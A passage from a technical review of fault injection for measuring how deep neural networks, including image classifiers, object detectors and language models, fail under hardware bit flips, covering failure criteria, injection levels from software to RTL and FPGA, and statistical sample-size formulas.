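Counting all SDCs together can misrepresent how well a protection works. *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports beam tests on GPUs in which error-correcting codes cut the SDC rates of three networks by 14% to 22%. Critical errors did not fall at the same rate as tolerable ones, so the overall reduction doesn't measure how many wrong decisions the codes prevented.

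### Criteria for steering, object detection and segmentation

Some networks output a number instead of a class. Chen and colleagues tested a driving model that predicts a steering angle, and counted a fault as an SDC if it shifted the angle by more than a threshold, which they set at 15, 30, 60 or 120 degrees. A 40-degree shift therefore counts as an SDC only under the two lower thresholds. The model's root-mean-square error without faults was already about 24 degrees, so the 15-degree threshold counts some shifts smaller than the model's ordinary errors.

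An object detector outputs a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence score. Researchers usually grade detectors by AP50, an average-precision score that accepts a predicted box if it overlaps the true one by at least half. AP50 is a poor measure of the effects of faults because it can miss phantom objects, which might make a car brake. *Global Clipper* (2024) points out that a fault can create low-confidence phantom objects that leave AP50 unchanged because the calculation gives them no weight.

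In *Hardware faults that matter*, Qutub, Geissler and colleagues (2022) proposed IVMOD, which instead measures the share of processed images in which a fault silently corrupts the detections, whatever their confidence scores. Using this measure, Gräfe and colleagues found that a single weight fault per image made the RetinaNet detector produce wrong detections in 4.2% of images.

Researchers who use IVMOD still count failures differently. *Global Clipper* combines silent errors and runs that produce infinity or NaN in one rate. *A Low-cost Strategic Monitoring Approach for Scalable and Interpretable Error Detection* (2023) treats infinity and NaN as DUEs because a system can easily detect them. It also counts an image as an SDC only if the number of false or missed objects rises, so a fault that removes a false detection does not count.

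Segmentation networks assign a class, such as road, sky or vegetation, to every pixel, and a few changed pixels may not matter. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues nevertheless counted every pixel that changed class because they wanted an unambiguous measure. Their error rate is in effect the share of pixels that change, so it is precise but does not show where the changes occur. A 1% error rate could come from pixels scattered along the edge of a road or from pixels covering a pedestrian.

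### Criteria for generated text

A language model can express a correct answer in many ways, so a changed output is not necessarily worse. Researchers therefore check whether the answer still solves the task. They also need the model to choose its words repeatably, because otherwise two runs can differ even without a fault.

*Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors* (Wen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents LLMEI, an injector built because general-purpose Python libraries for flipping bits are too slow for models with billions of parameters. LLMEI treats the stored numbers as integers and flips their bits with PyTorch's own operations, which made injection more than 1,000 times faster.

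The team flipped random bits in the parameters at rates from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁴. They tested three models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems from the 2024 AIME, an American school competition. They tested eight sizes of model from three families on the LiveCodeBench programming benchmark. They repeated each setting ten times and reported the average pass@1, the share of problems a model solves on its first attempt. The experiments took 3,200 GPU hours.

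Wen and colleagues sorted the corrupted answers into four categories:

- **Token corruption:** meaningless or endlessly repeated fragments of text.
- **Language drift:** grammatical text that switches between languages, such as English and Chinese.
- **Logical corruption:** fluent text with contradictions, wrong derivations or loops.
- **Premature termination:** an answer that stops before the reasoning is finished.

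In mathematics, logical corruption dominated at low error rates, language drift and premature termination appeared at intermediate rates, and token corruption dominated at high rates. The shift was much more abrupt in code, where logical corruption dominated up to a rate of 10⁻⁹ and every corrupted answer above that rate was token corruption.

Wen and colleagues call all four categories hallucinations, though the term usually means fluent but false text. Separating such text from the other failures matters for safety because a simple check could catch meaningless fragments or a missing ending, whereas a fluent but wrong derivation, the mildest corruption, is a silent error and the hardest to notice.

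Many of the logical errors at the lowest fault rates probably came from the model itself rather than from injected faults. A model with 8 billion parameters at 16 bits each has 128 billion bits, so a rate of 10⁻¹² means an average of 0.13 flips per trial, or about one flip across all ten trials. Models also make logical mistakes without any faults.

The number of flips also helps explain why some larger models started to lose accuracy at lower rates than smaller ones, since a larger model receives more flips at the same rate. It also complicates comparisons between parts of a model. Faults did the most harm in the attention layers, which relate words to one another, and in the feed-forward layers, which hold more than 60% of the parameters and so receive the most flips. The table that converts input words into numbers was the most robust. Size can't fully explain these differences, because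 the output layer was noticeably more fragile than the input table, although it is usually as large. Wen and colleagues suggest that the input table is robust because the model uses it only once, to encode the input.

The highest rates are far above what radiation causes on the ground. At the neutron rate that Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues quote for on-chip memory, unprotected cells would take about 21 hours to reach 10⁻¹⁰ and about 2,400 years to reach 10⁻⁴. Wen and colleagues list typical hardware conditions only up to 10⁻⁵, for systems exposed to radiation. Their highest rates are more useful for studying how models collapse than for predicting ordinary soft errors.

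### One experiment, several failure rates

Suppose a researcher flips one bit for each of 1,000 images. Without faults the network classifies 800 of them correctly. With the faults, 30 images go from right to wrong, 10 go from wrong to right and 10 go from one wrong class to another. The same results support six different figures:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Changed predictions (SDC-1) | (30 + 10 + 10) / 1,000 | 5% |
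| Right answers lost, out of all images | 30 / 1,000 | 3% |
| Right answers lost, out of those right without faults | 30 / 800 | 3.75% |
| Fall in accuracy | 80% − 78% | 2 points |
| Accuracy with faults | 780 / 1,000 | 78% |
| Wrong answers with faults | 220 / 1,000 | 22% |

Researchers use several of these measures. Li and colleagues' SDC-1 gives 5%. Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, counted only images that the network classified correctly without the fault, which gives 3.75%. Mahmoud and colleagues also used only such images. *Thales* (2022) proposes "resiliency accuracy", the accuracy given that a fault has occurred, which is 78% here. An "error rate" given without a definition could mean 5%, 3.75% or 22%. Most of the 22% is not due to faults, because the network also misclassified 190 of those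 220 images without the fault.

The fall in accuracy is the easiest figure to misread, because predictions that the faults correct offset those they spoil. If 30 images had gone from wrong to right instead of 10, accuracy would not have changed, although the faults would have altered 7% of the predictions. Accuracy is a reasonable measure for a photo-sorting service, where only the total number of mistakes matters, but in a car, a correction elsewhere does not make up for a fault that turns "pedestrian" into "road". Counting changed predictions also requires no correct labels, so it works on unlabelled images from the field.

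Counting crashes and invalid numbers separately can change the figures further. Geissler and colleagues checked every layer for infinity and NaN and counted those runs separately. If five of the 30 lost answers had involved NaN, the SDC rate would be 25 out of 800, or 3.1%, and the DUE rate would be 0.6%. A researcher who did not check for NaN would report all 30 as silent errors.

The fault model can affect the measured failure rate even more than the failure criterion does. Mahmoud and colleagues measured a failure rate of slightly under 1%, while Gräfe and colleagues report 11.8% for VGG16 without protection. Both injected a single fault per image, but Mahmoud and colleagues flipped any bit of an 8-bit activation, while Gräfe and colleagues flipped only exponent bits, in weights. The higher rate therefore doesn't show that VGG16 is exceptionally fragile. Only eight bits of a 32-bit floating-point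 number belong to the exponent, so if flips in the other 24 seldom matter, spreading the faults evenly over all the bits would reduce the 11.8% to about 3%.

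## Choosing the level at which faults are injected

An injected fault represents a physical event in a chip, and the researcher has to decide how closely to model the hardware. A bit flip in a layer's output takes seconds to test but may not resemble the effect of any real fault. A bit flip in one register of a simulated chip is much more realistic, but the simulation can be thousands of times slower. Most injectors work at one of five levels.

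| Level | What a researcher can corrupt | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Network software | Weights and activations | Memory addresses, control signals, partial sums inside the chip |
| Machine instructions | Any register value that an instruction uses, including addresses | Caches, schedulers, idle hardware |
| Microarchitecture (a simulator of the chip's main blocks) | Bits in register files, caches and other memories | The logic inside the blocks |
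| Register-transfer level (RTL) and logic gates | Any register or, at gate level, any wire | Long programs, because of the time they take |
| Emulation on an FPGA | A copy of the design in reconfigurable circuits, or the memory that configures them | Effects specific to the final chip |

### Network software

PyTorchFI, TensorFI and the other tools described earlier work at the top level. Their main advantage is speed. Buccellato and colleagues needed an average of 0.7 seconds to corrupt a network in TensorFlow and 2.1 seconds to run it on a desktop GPU. The injector needs no information about the chip, so it cannot account for how the chip divides up the calculation.

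This matters because a chip uses the same register for many calculations. For example, a systolic array with two rows and two columns might keep its weights in place, with 3 and 2 in the first column and 1 and 4 in the second. Each input is a pair of activations, a₁ for the top row and a₂ for the bottom row, so the first column calculates 3a₁ + 2a₂ and the second calculates a₁ + 4a₂.

Now a particle flips one bit of the register that holds the 3, turning binary 011 into 111, so the weight becomes 7. Four inputs pass through the array before the chip reloads the register.

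| Input (a₁, a₂) | First column, correct | First column, faulty | Second column |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 7 | 11 | 9 |
| (5, 0) | 15 | 35 | 5 |
| (0, 3) | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| (2, 1) | 8 | 16 | 6 |

One flipped bit corrupted three outputs, and the fourth stayed correct only because its activation was zero. In a convolutional layer that applies the same weight at a thousand positions, the flip could corrupt a thousand outputs, whereas a software injector that flips a bit in one output corrupts only that output.

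Flipping the stored weight in software gives the same result as the register flip, provided that the chip streams all the layer's inputs past the weight before reloading it. Activation faults are harder to reproduce. If a flip hits an activation halfway along a row of 256 columns, the first 128 columns have already used the correct value, so only the other 128 outputs can be wrong. Software can't reproduce this pattern by flipping the activation before the layer runs, which would affect all 256 outputs, or by flipping an output, which would affect only one.

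Control signals have no counterpart in the network's software. *ENFOR-SA*, by Tonetto, Traiola and colleagues, describes an example from Gemmini, an open-source systolic array. In one of its modes, the sums stay in place while weights and activations move. Each processing element has a control bit that makes it replace its partial sum with that of the element above. The array uses this bit to load starting values and read out results. If a fault sets the bit during a calculation, the element loses its own partial sum. It also passes the bit to the element below, so the error spreads down the column, and faults in the upper rows do the most damage.

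Permanent faults widen the gap further. *FLARE* (2026), a method for locating defective elements, considers a 4×4 array in which the weight register of one element has a stuck bit. The fault can add an error to every multiply-accumulate operation in that element. A layer with a 64×64 weight matrix fills such an array 256 times, so a single defect can affect 256 regularly spaced weights. A software campaign that corrupts one random weight per run does not reproduce this pattern.

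### Machine instructions

One level down, researchers corrupt the program that the processor executes. The standard tool for Nvidia GPUs is Nvidia's own NVBitFI. Tsai, Hari and colleagues (2021), in *NVBitFI*, explain that some earlier tools required recompiling the program's source code, and some slowed the program unacceptably. NVBitFI instead modifies the machine code as the program runs, and only in the few kernels (routines that run on the GPU) where it needs to. In its usual mode it flips a bit in the register that receives an instruction's result.

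GPU machine code differs between manufacturers, so a fault injected into one manufacturer's code has no exact equivalent in another's. *BitIR* (2026) instead injects faults into the compiler's intermediate code, before the compiler translates it for a particular GPU, so the same fault can be tested on GPUs from different manufacturers.

Injecting faults at the instruction level also produces address errors, because many instructions calculate memory addresses instead of the network's numbers. A wrong address can crash the program. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* shows how much this matters for language models. Chai, Liu and colleagues adapted NVBitFI to inject up to eight faults per run and tested six models, with 124 million to 3.2 billion parameters, on an Nvidia A100. They counted any change in the generated text as a silent corruption.

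Averaged over the models, 21.7% of runs with one flipped bit crashed or gave a different answer, compared with 85.6% of runs with eight. If each flip independently had a 21.7% chance of causing either outcome, eight flips would do so in 1 − 0.783⁸ = 85.9% of runs. On this measure, flips scattered at random behave almost independently, so the eight-fault runs add little to what single-fault runs predict.

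Most of the extra failures were crashes. A run that crashes cannot end in a silent corruption, and the rate of silent corruptions rose slowly or levelled off. The researchers could identify the cause of more than 90% of the crashes, usually an illegal memory access or a reference to a register that did not exist.

Chai and colleagues also traced 200 silent corruptions to individual instructions. In 89% of them, the fault had changed a number, usually by a lot. The other 11% were address errors, in which a correct number ended up in the wrong place in memory. A tool that flips bits in weights or activations would miss the address errors and nearly all the crashes.

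Silent corruption depended much more than crashes on which bit was flipped. Flips in the low-order bits caused silent corruption in less than 1% of runs, while flips in the top exponent bit caused it in 23.4% of runs for GPT-2 and 24.2% for Llama 3.2. Even flips in the lowest bit caused crashes in about 26% of runs, because a flip in any bit of an address makes the address wrong. Protecting only the exponent bits would therefore remove most of the silent errors but few of the crashes.

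Instruction types differed as well. Shifts and other instructions often used for addresses were the most vulnerable, but language models execute them rarely. The additions and matrix multiplications that dominate the work were among the most robust. Chai and colleagues used this to estimate a model's overall vulnerability from its instructions:

V ≈ p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

where pᵢ is the share of executed instructions that are of type i and vᵢ is the measured probability that a fault in such an instruction causes a failure. The estimate was within 24% of the directly measured value for five of the six models and 29.3% off for the sixth. It tended to be too high, probably because instructions depend on one another.

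The vulnerability analysis took about 1,750 GPU hours, and summarising a single news article meant executing trillions of instructions. The team could not run whole test sets, so it used a single question or passage from each. Where it scored answers by accuracy, it chose a question that the model answered correctly without faults. Since the choice of inputs alone can change a failure rate tenfold, the results are weak evidence of how the tasks rank by vulnerability. The pattern across bits and instruction types is probably more reliable, since it follows from the number format and what the instructions do.

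### Comparing software and instruction-level injection

Engineers often use injection to choose between protections, and a biased method might still rank them correctly. Esposito, Guerrero-Balaguera and colleagues tested this in *Evaluating Different Fault Injection Abstractions on the Assessment of DNN SW Hardening*. They protected each of three image classifiers (LeNet-5, MobileNetV2 and ResNet-18) in three ways, all of which limit the size of activations so that a huge wrong value cannot spread. Swap ReLU6 replaces ReLU with a version capped at 6, Ranger restricts values to a valid range, and Adaptive Clipper combines limits with further training of the weights.

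At instruction level, an adapted NVBitFI imitated permanent faults by holding one bit at 0 or 1 in a register, or at the input or output of an arithmetic unit, for one thread on one of the GPU's processors. Injecting every possible fault of this kind took 10,496 runs for the registers and 1,536 for the arithmetic units. At software level, a modified PyTorchFI flipped bits in weights and activations.

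To make the two comparable, the team calculated a bit error rate by dividing the number of times each stuck bit changed a value by the number of times the program used the register. The team then flipped random bits in software at rates in the same range.

The software campaign took about three hours and the instruction-level campaign about 96. These times are only a rough guide to how much computation each method needs, because the software campaign ran on a six-node cluster with data-centre GPUs and the instruction-level campaign ran on a workstation with one consumer GPU.

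Software injection made the networks look safer than instruction-level injection did. It caused critical SDCs in at most 10% of cases, compared with up to 31% at instruction level. It caused no crashes, while register faults in MobileNetV2 caused crashes or hangs in up to 47.5% of runs. The best protection also differed between the two levels. The table shows the accuracy of two of the networks at matched error rates of up to 10⁻⁵, with faults in the weights (software level) or in the arithmetic units (instruction level).

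| Network and level | No protection | Adaptive Clipper | Swap ReLU6 | Ranger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2, software | 66.6% | 72.5% | **81.6%** | 69.4% |
| MobileNetV2, instructions | 34.3% | 49.1% | 60.6% | **68.5%** |
| ResNet-18, software | 30.7% | 41.3% | 30.6% | **43.9%** |
| ResNet-18, instructions | 67.3% | 50.4% | **71.7%** | 42.5% |

For ResNet-18, Ranger was the best choice when faults were injected in software and the worst when they were injected at instruction level, where the network was 25 points less accurate with Ranger than with no protection.

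The study is good evidence that the ranking can change, but a poor guide to which protection to use. Its discussion of critical errors in MobileNetV2 names Swap ReLU6 as the best protection in software and Adaptive Clipper as the best at instruction level, and its conclusion reverses the two. It also lists different fault-free accuracies for the same protected MobileNetV2 in the two halves of the comparison, such as 82.5% and 72.8% with Swap ReLU6. Part of the disagreement may also come from the fault pattern rather than the injection level, because a stuck bit corrupts the same position repeatedly, while the software flips landed at random.

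### Microarchitecture

An instruction-level injector corrupts only values that the program is using, but a particle can strike anywhere, including registers that no thread occupies and cache lines that the program will never read again. Microarchitecture-level injectors can reproduce such strikes because they simulate the chip's memories cycle by cycle.

Yang, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *GPU Reliability Assessment*, compared the two levels on 11 general GPU programs. They injected faults with NVBitFI on a real GPU and with gpuFI-4 on a simulated GPU of nearly the same design. The simulator can place faults only in registers that are in use, so they scaled its results down to account for the unused ones. For example, if 20% of flips in the used registers cause a failure and the program uses a tenth of the register file, the vulnerability factor of the whole file is 2%.

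This correction can change the ranking of the programs, because a program may be sensitive to faults but occupy little of the chip. LUD, which factorises matrices, had silent corruptions in 74.47% of instruction-level runs, which would make it a top priority for protection, but its microarchitecture-level rate was extremely low. Of the 55 pairs of programs, 23 (42%) ranked in opposite orders at the two levels.

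The researchers then ran every calculation three times and took a majority vote. In tests with NVBitFI, this removed the silent corruptions. In the simulator some remained, because a bit flip can hit a finished result waiting in a cache. The chip then writes the wrong value to memory without any instruction reading it again, so the vote doesn't check it.

The simulations took 1,258 machine days, compared with 10 for NVBitFI. Chai and colleagues rejected this level for language models because it requires too much computation and because Nvidia does not publish the internal design of its newest GPUs, so the available simulators describe older ones.

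Yang and colleagues treat the microarchitecture results as the ground truth, which gives those results too much credit. Their simulator, gpuFI-4, injected faults into five kinds of memory and none into the arithmetic logic. Manufacturers often protect those memories with error-correcting codes, so on a protected GPU the faults that matter may be the ones the simulator leaves out. The programs tested were also not modern neural networks, so the 42% figure may not apply to such networks.

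### Register-transfer level and gates

RTL simulation covers the registers inside the logic, but injecting every possible fault takes a lot of computation. *Thales* simulated a 32×32 systolic array running one small 7×7 convolutional layer and flipped every bit of every register at every clock cycle. Each injection took only about 0.3 seconds, but there were 2.629 billion of them, so the study took 216,000 CPU hours, or about 25 years on a single processor. For layers from real networks, *Thales* sampled the faults instead.

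Another way to save time is to inject several faults per run. *RTL Fault Injection of a Deployed Graph Neural Network Trigger* (2026) studied a network that helps the Belle II particle physics experiment select collisions worth recording. The design has 211,245 signals, and testing each in its own run would have taken about 488 days even with parallel simulations. The team instead injected one fault every 1,846 nanoseconds, the time an input takes to pass through the design. Each run simulates about 250,000 nanoseconds and contains about 135 faults.

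Injecting 135 faults in each run makes failures harder to explain, because any of the faults could be responsible. The researchers therefore targeted one part of the design in each run, which shows which part is fragile but not which bit. The injected fault rate is also several orders of magnitude higher than the real radiation rate at the detector, so the share of failed runs is not the probability that a single fault causes a failure.

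At gate level, researchers can also disturb the wires between registers. *RedMulE-FT* (2025) reports such a test of a matrix multiplication engine, in which 7.08% of injected faults caused an error. Many of the others were probably masked because they struck parts of the circuit that were idle at the time. Even this gate-level test was incomplete because it left out the networks that distribute the clock and reset signals, where one fault could disturb many registers at once.

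### Emulation on programmable chips

An FPGA can run a hardware design much faster than a simulator can. To inject faults, researchers either extend the design with circuits that corrupt chosen signals or flip bits in the memory that configures the FPGA.

Buccellato and colleagues took the second approach with AMD's Deep Learning Processing Unit, an accelerator for FPGAs. They flipped one configuration bit at a time, reloaded the chip and classified 500 images, repeating this for 5,000 faults in each of 14 image classifiers. They then ran the same networks in TensorFlow with flipped bits in the weights or stuck bits in the activations. The table gives the average share of faults that had each effect.

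| Effect on the 500 images | Hardware | Software, weights | Software, activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.07% | 0.13% | 22.76% |
| Scores change, but no predicted class | 0.28% | 50.14% | 58.02% |
| Up to 10% of predicted classes change | 5.92% | 24.51% | 12.68% |
| More than 10% of predicted classes change | 6.61% | 25.22% | 6.54% |
| Crash or hang | 1.12% | 0% | 0% |

The study's conclusion that software campaigns tend to underestimate the impact of faults holds only for faults that have some effect. Among these, 98% of hardware faults changed at least one predicted class or stopped the chip, compared with about half of the weight faults and a quarter of the activation faults in software. Across all injected faults, weight flips in software changed predictions four times as often as hardware faults did, so an engineer who multiplied the software figure by a raw fault rate would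 overestimate the number of failures.

Two features of the experiment exaggerate the contrast. Many configuration bits control nothing that the design uses, so flipping them has no effect. The accelerator also used 8-bit integers, while the software used 32-bit floating point, in which nearly any flip changes some score slightly. Only 0.13% of weight faults were masked, partly because of the number format and the strict definition of masking.

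The hardware faults had a similar mix of effects in all 14 networks, whereas the software results varied greatly between networks. Choosing a robust network by software injection might therefore improve reliability little on this accelerator. It is unclear how far this extends to other chips, because a flipped configuration bit changes the circuit itself and stays flipped until the chip is reloaded, a weakness that GPUs and fixed accelerators do not have.

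Each hardware injection took about 10.5 seconds, almost four times as long as in software, and reloading the chip took 9.4 of those seconds. The 70,000 injections would take about 204 hours on one board, or under three days on the three boards the team used. Using several boards could make the results less consistent, however. Ruospo, Matana Luza and colleagues (2021) cite experiments on 26 FPGAs in which the results varied between devices and with temperature.

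Low-level methods can also disagree with one another. In their 2026 comparison, Ahmadilivani and colleagues used the four methods described earlier to assess a small tensor core, the GPU unit that multiplies matrices. They tested one version for 32-bit floating point and one for posits, an alternative number format.

| Method | Time per run | Vulnerability factor, floating point | Vulnerability factor, posits |
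|---|---|---|---|
| Logic simulation | 1.7 s | 64.4% | 75.8% |
| Emulation | 0.9 s | 5.3% | 26.5% |
| Structural simulation | 0.05 s | 87.0% | 88.0% |
| Petri net | under 0.00005 s | 32.7% | 34.0% |

Logic simulation and emulation, the two methods that the paper recommends for accurate results, give vulnerability factors that differ 12-fold for floating point. The paper attributes this to the number of storage cells in each version of the circuit. That may explain the floating-point result, where the simulated circuit had 45,248 cells and the emulated one 24,256, but it cannot explain the posit result, where both circuits had 20,352 cells and the vulnerability factors still differed almost threefold. The posit version was more vulnerable under both methods, but the largest errors, which are the most likely to change a network's answer, occurred in the floating-point version.

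### Combining levels

Cross-level simulation uses a detailed model only for the part of the calculation that the fault affects directly, and a fast model for the rest. There are two main ways to do this.

Fernandes dos Santos, Rodriguez Condia and colleagues (2021), in *Revealing GPUs Vulnerabilities by Combining Register-Transfer and Software-Level Fault Injection*, injected faults into a register-transfer-level (RTL) model of a GPU and catalogued their effects on the results of instructions. They then used NVBitFI to inject those effects into whole programs. This took tens of hours, compared with the tens of years an evaluation entirely at RTL would need. Injecting only single-bit flips underestimated the error rate by 18% on average and by up to 48%.

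*Understanding the Effects of Permanent Faults in GPU's Parallelism Management* (2023) extends the idea to the units that schedule, fetch and decode instructions, which NVBitFI cannot reach by itself. The researchers simulated the unit under test gate by gate and the rest of the GPU at RTL. They sorted the faults by the instruction errors they caused, such as a wrong operation or operand, and imitated those errors on a real GPU. This method can only reproduce errors that appeared in the detailed simulation, and those errors depend on the programs simulated. The simulated GPU may also differ from the real one.

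The second way runs the detailed model during the network's own calculation, so there is no catalogue. *ENFOR-SA* does this for systolic arrays:

1. PyTorch runs the network normally until it reaches the layer chosen for the fault.
2. The tool cuts out one tile, a block of weights and activations small enough for the array to process in one go.
3. An RTL simulation of the array multiplies the tile, and the tool flips one bit in a register or control signal on the way.
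4. The tool puts the result, right or wrong, back into the layer's output.
5. PyTorch runs the remaining layers and gives the network's decision.

The experiments covered nearly 42 million fault injections in ten networks, including the software-only runs used for comparison. Cross-level injection was 6% slower than software injection on average and 14.7% slower in the worst case. The extra time is small because a layer consists of many tiles and the tool simulates only one.

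The often-quoted speed-up of 569 times comes from a different experiment, which compared *ENFOR-SA* with simulating the whole chip, including its processor and memories. It is the average over five array sizes for the first layer of ResNet-50. For an 8×8 array, the time fell from 76 minutes to 5.9 seconds. *ENFOR-SA* simulated every tile of the layer in this experiment, so the speed-up came from leaving out the rest of the chip. The speed-up should be larger in a real campaign, which simulates only one tile.

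Software injection made the networks look more vulnerable than the cross-level method did. For some of these networks, the table gives the share of faults that changed the predicted class.

| Network | Software injection | Cross-level injection (8×8 array) |
|---|---|---|
| DeiT-T (vision transformer) | 9.95% | 0.91% |
| DeiT-S (vision transformer) | 9.02% | 0.85% |
| MobileNetV2 | 2.67% | 1.00% |
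| GoogLeNet | 0.97% | 0.61% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.97% | 0.34% |
| Average of all ten | 2.98% | 0.55% |

The software estimate was more than five times too high on average, and the ratio ranged from 1.6 for GoogLeNet to 11 for DeiT-T, so dividing by five would not correct it. The transformers were by far the most fragile networks in software, but MobileNetV2 was slightly more fragile at RTL.

Esposito and colleagues found the opposite bias, in which software injection produced too few critical errors. The two results are compatible because the studies injected different faults. *ENFOR-SA* flips a bit once, in hardware that masks many such flips before they reach the layer's output. Esposito and colleagues injected stuck bits in GPU registers, which keep corrupting values for as long as the program runs. Software injection can therefore overestimate or underestimate critical errors, depending on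 the type of fault and the chip.

In a check on random matrix multiplications, *ENFOR-SA* gave exactly the same faulty outputs as HDFIT, an established RTL injector, when both injected the same faults. But both simulate only the grid of processing elements. Neither models faults in the on-chip buffers, the circuits that move data or the controller that issues commands to the array, though these parts also hold bits that can flip.

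## Deciding how many faults to inject

Injecting every possible fault is practical only for small networks. ResNet-20, an image classifier with 268,346 weights, has more than 17 million possible stuck-at faults in its weights, because each of the 32 bits in a weight can stick at 0 or at 1. Ruospo, Gavarini and colleagues injected them all in *Assessing Convolutional Neural Networks Reliability through Statistical Fault Injections* (2023) and ran 10,000 test images for each fault, which took about 37 days on a desktop GPU.

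Most researchers inject a random sample instead and use its failure rate to estimate the true one. In *Statistical Fault Injection* (2009), Leveugle, Calvez and colleagues pointed out that published experiments of this kind never quantified the confidence in their results. They showed how to calculate the number of faults needed for a given precision, and researchers have since used their formula widely for neural networks.

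### The sample-size formula

The number of faults to inject is

n = N / (1 + e²(N − 1) / (t²p(1 − p)))

where

- **N** is the number of possible faults, called the population;
- **e** is the margin of error as a fraction, so 1% is 0.01;
- **t** depends on the confidence level, and is 1.96 for 95% and 2.576 for 99%;
- **p** is the expected probability that a fault causes a failure.

The formula comes from the standard error of a proportion. If each of n random faults has a probability p of causing a failure, the measured failure rate has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). Sampling without repeats from a finite population of N faults multiplies this error by √((N − n)/(N − 1)), which is zero when the sample includes every fault. Setting t standard errors equal to e and solving for n gives the formula.

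ResNet8, a small image classifier that Bires and colleagues tested, has 9,437,184 possible single-bit flips in its activations. For a 1% margin at 99% confidence with p = 0.5, the calculation is:

- e²(N − 1) = 0.0001 × 9,437,183 = 943.7
- t²p(1 − p) = 2.576² × 0.25 = 1.659
- n = 9,437,184 / (1 + 943.7/1.659) ≈ 16,560

One flip in 570 is therefore enough. A network with a thousand times as many possible flips would need only 29 more injections.

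Researchers do not know p before the campaign, so they usually set it to 0.5. This is the safe choice because p(1 − p) is largest there, but it leads to many more injections than necessary when failures are rare. With p = 0.01, the formula gives 657 injections instead of 16,560.

### Rare failures

A 1% margin of error means one percentage point either way. That is precise enough for a failure probability of 30%, but if the true probability is 0.01%, any estimate from zero to about a hundred times the true value falls within the margin.

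The planned margin of error is a worst case. The actual margin shrinks when failures are rare, but more slowly than the failure probability, so the relative error grows. The table shows what 16,560 injections give for different true probabilities. The last column shows how many injections are needed to measure each probability to within a tenth of its value at 95% confidence, assuming a very large population.

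| True failure probability | Expected failures in 16,560 injections | Margin at 99% confidence | Injections needed to be within 10% of the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,656 | ±0.6 points | 3,500 |
| 1% | 166 | ±0.2 points | 38,000 |
| 0.1% | 17 | ±0.06 points | 384,000 |
| 0.01% | 1.7 | ±0.02 points | 3.8 million |
| 0.001% | 0.17 | ±0.006 points | 38 million |

In the last two rows the margin is larger than the probability itself. The last column grows tenfold with each row because a 10% margin requires about 384 observed failures (1.96²/0.1²), however rare failures are. Bires and colleagues needed about one second per injection in one campaign on DeiT-Tiny, a small vision transformer. At that speed, 38 million injections would take more than a year. This is one reason to calculate vulnerability instead, as semi-analytical methods such as DeepVigor+ do.

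A campaign with no failures only puts an upper bound on the failure probability. If the true probability is q, the chance of no failures in n injections is (1 − q)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when q is about 3/n. So 16,560 injections without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that the probability is below about 0.018%. If the true probability were 0.01%, about one in five campaigns of this size would have no failures.

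Some researchers skip the formula and stop injecting faults when the average result settles. *RAPID-DNN* (2026), a method for partitioning networks on edge devices, uses 50 injection trials per estimate because the mean accuracy loss of one network changed little beyond 40 to 50 trials. This may be enough to compare average losses, but an average can look settled because a rare, severe fault hasn't come up yet. If a fault occurs in one trial in a hundred, there is a 60% chance that it won't appear in 50 trials.

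### Separate estimates for layers and bits

Engineers who want to protect only part of a network need to know which part is most vulnerable, and a sample drawn from the whole network provides little information about this. For ResNet-20, the formula gives a sample of 16,625 faults, of which only 27 land in the first layer. With 27 injections, the margin of error can be as wide as 25 percentage points, and each bit position receives less than one injection on average.

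Ruospo and colleagues therefore applied the formula separately to each layer, and then to each bit position in each layer. All sample sizes in the table are for a 1% margin of error at 99% confidence.

| What gets its own estimate | ResNet-20: estimates | ResNet-20: injections | MobileNetV2: injections |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole network | 1 | 16,625 | 16,639 |
| Each layer | 20 | 307,650 | 838,988 |
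| Each bit position in each layer | 640 | 4,885,760 | 14,894,400 |

The number of injections rises because every population needs its own sample, and the formula saves few injections when a population is small. Each bit position in ResNet-20's first layer has 864 possible faults, and the formula requires injecting 821 of them. The full set of 640 estimates requires injecting 28% of all possible faults. Even then, about six of the 640 could fall outside their margins by chance, although the true number is probably lower because assuming p = 0.5 overstates the margin for most bits.

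A uniformly random sample of faults from the whole network gives a sound estimate of the average failure probability, even when some faults are much more dangerous than others. At ResNet-20's true rate of 1.16%, the margin of error of this estimate is about 0.2 points. The paper calls the sample statistically invalid because its margin, averaged over ResNet-20's layers, was 1.57%. That is a good reason not to draw conclusions about individual layers from the sample, but it does not invalidate the overall estimate.

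### Data-aware sampling

Most bit positions in a floating-point weight are nearly harmless, so using p = 0.5 for all of them wastes injections. Ruospo and colleagues estimated p for each bit position from the stored weights, without injecting anything. They calculated how much a flip in position i changes a weight on average:

D(i) = f₀(i) × D₀₁(i) + f₁(i) × D₁₀(i)

Here f₀ and f₁ are the shares of weights with a 0 or a 1 in that position, and D₀₁ and D₁₀ are the average changes when the bit flips from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. They then rescaled the results to run from 0 to 0.5 and used them as p in the formula.

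The top exponent bit causes by far the largest change, so it gets p = 0.5 and a full sample, while the other positions get far fewer injections. This cut the total number of injections from 4,885,760 to 207,837 for ResNet-20 and from 14,894,400 to 778,951 for MobileNetV2. Compared with the exhaustive campaign, the average margin for ResNet-20's layers was 0.08 points, almost as good as the 0.06 points from the larger sample.

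The method assumes that the size of a change predicts how often it causes a failure. If faults in a bit position caused failures more often than its p suggests, its sample would be too small to achieve the planned margin of error. The assumption worked for these two networks. In ResNet-20, no fault in the lowest 20 bit positions caused a wrong prediction.

The saving also depends on the number format. In an 8-bit integer, no single bit position matters far more than the others, so the same rule would cut the number of injections in a large layer only about threefold, compared with 23-fold for ResNet-20's floating-point weights.

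### Iterative sampling

Another way to avoid the cost of p = 0.5 is to let the first results determine the rest of the sample. Ruospo, Sonza Reorda and colleagues (2025), in *An Effective Iterative Statistical Fault Injection Methodology for Deep Neural Networks*, did this in four steps:

1. Inject a first sample, sized with p = 0.5 and a wide margin such as 5%.
2. Calculate the observed failure rate and its actual margin.
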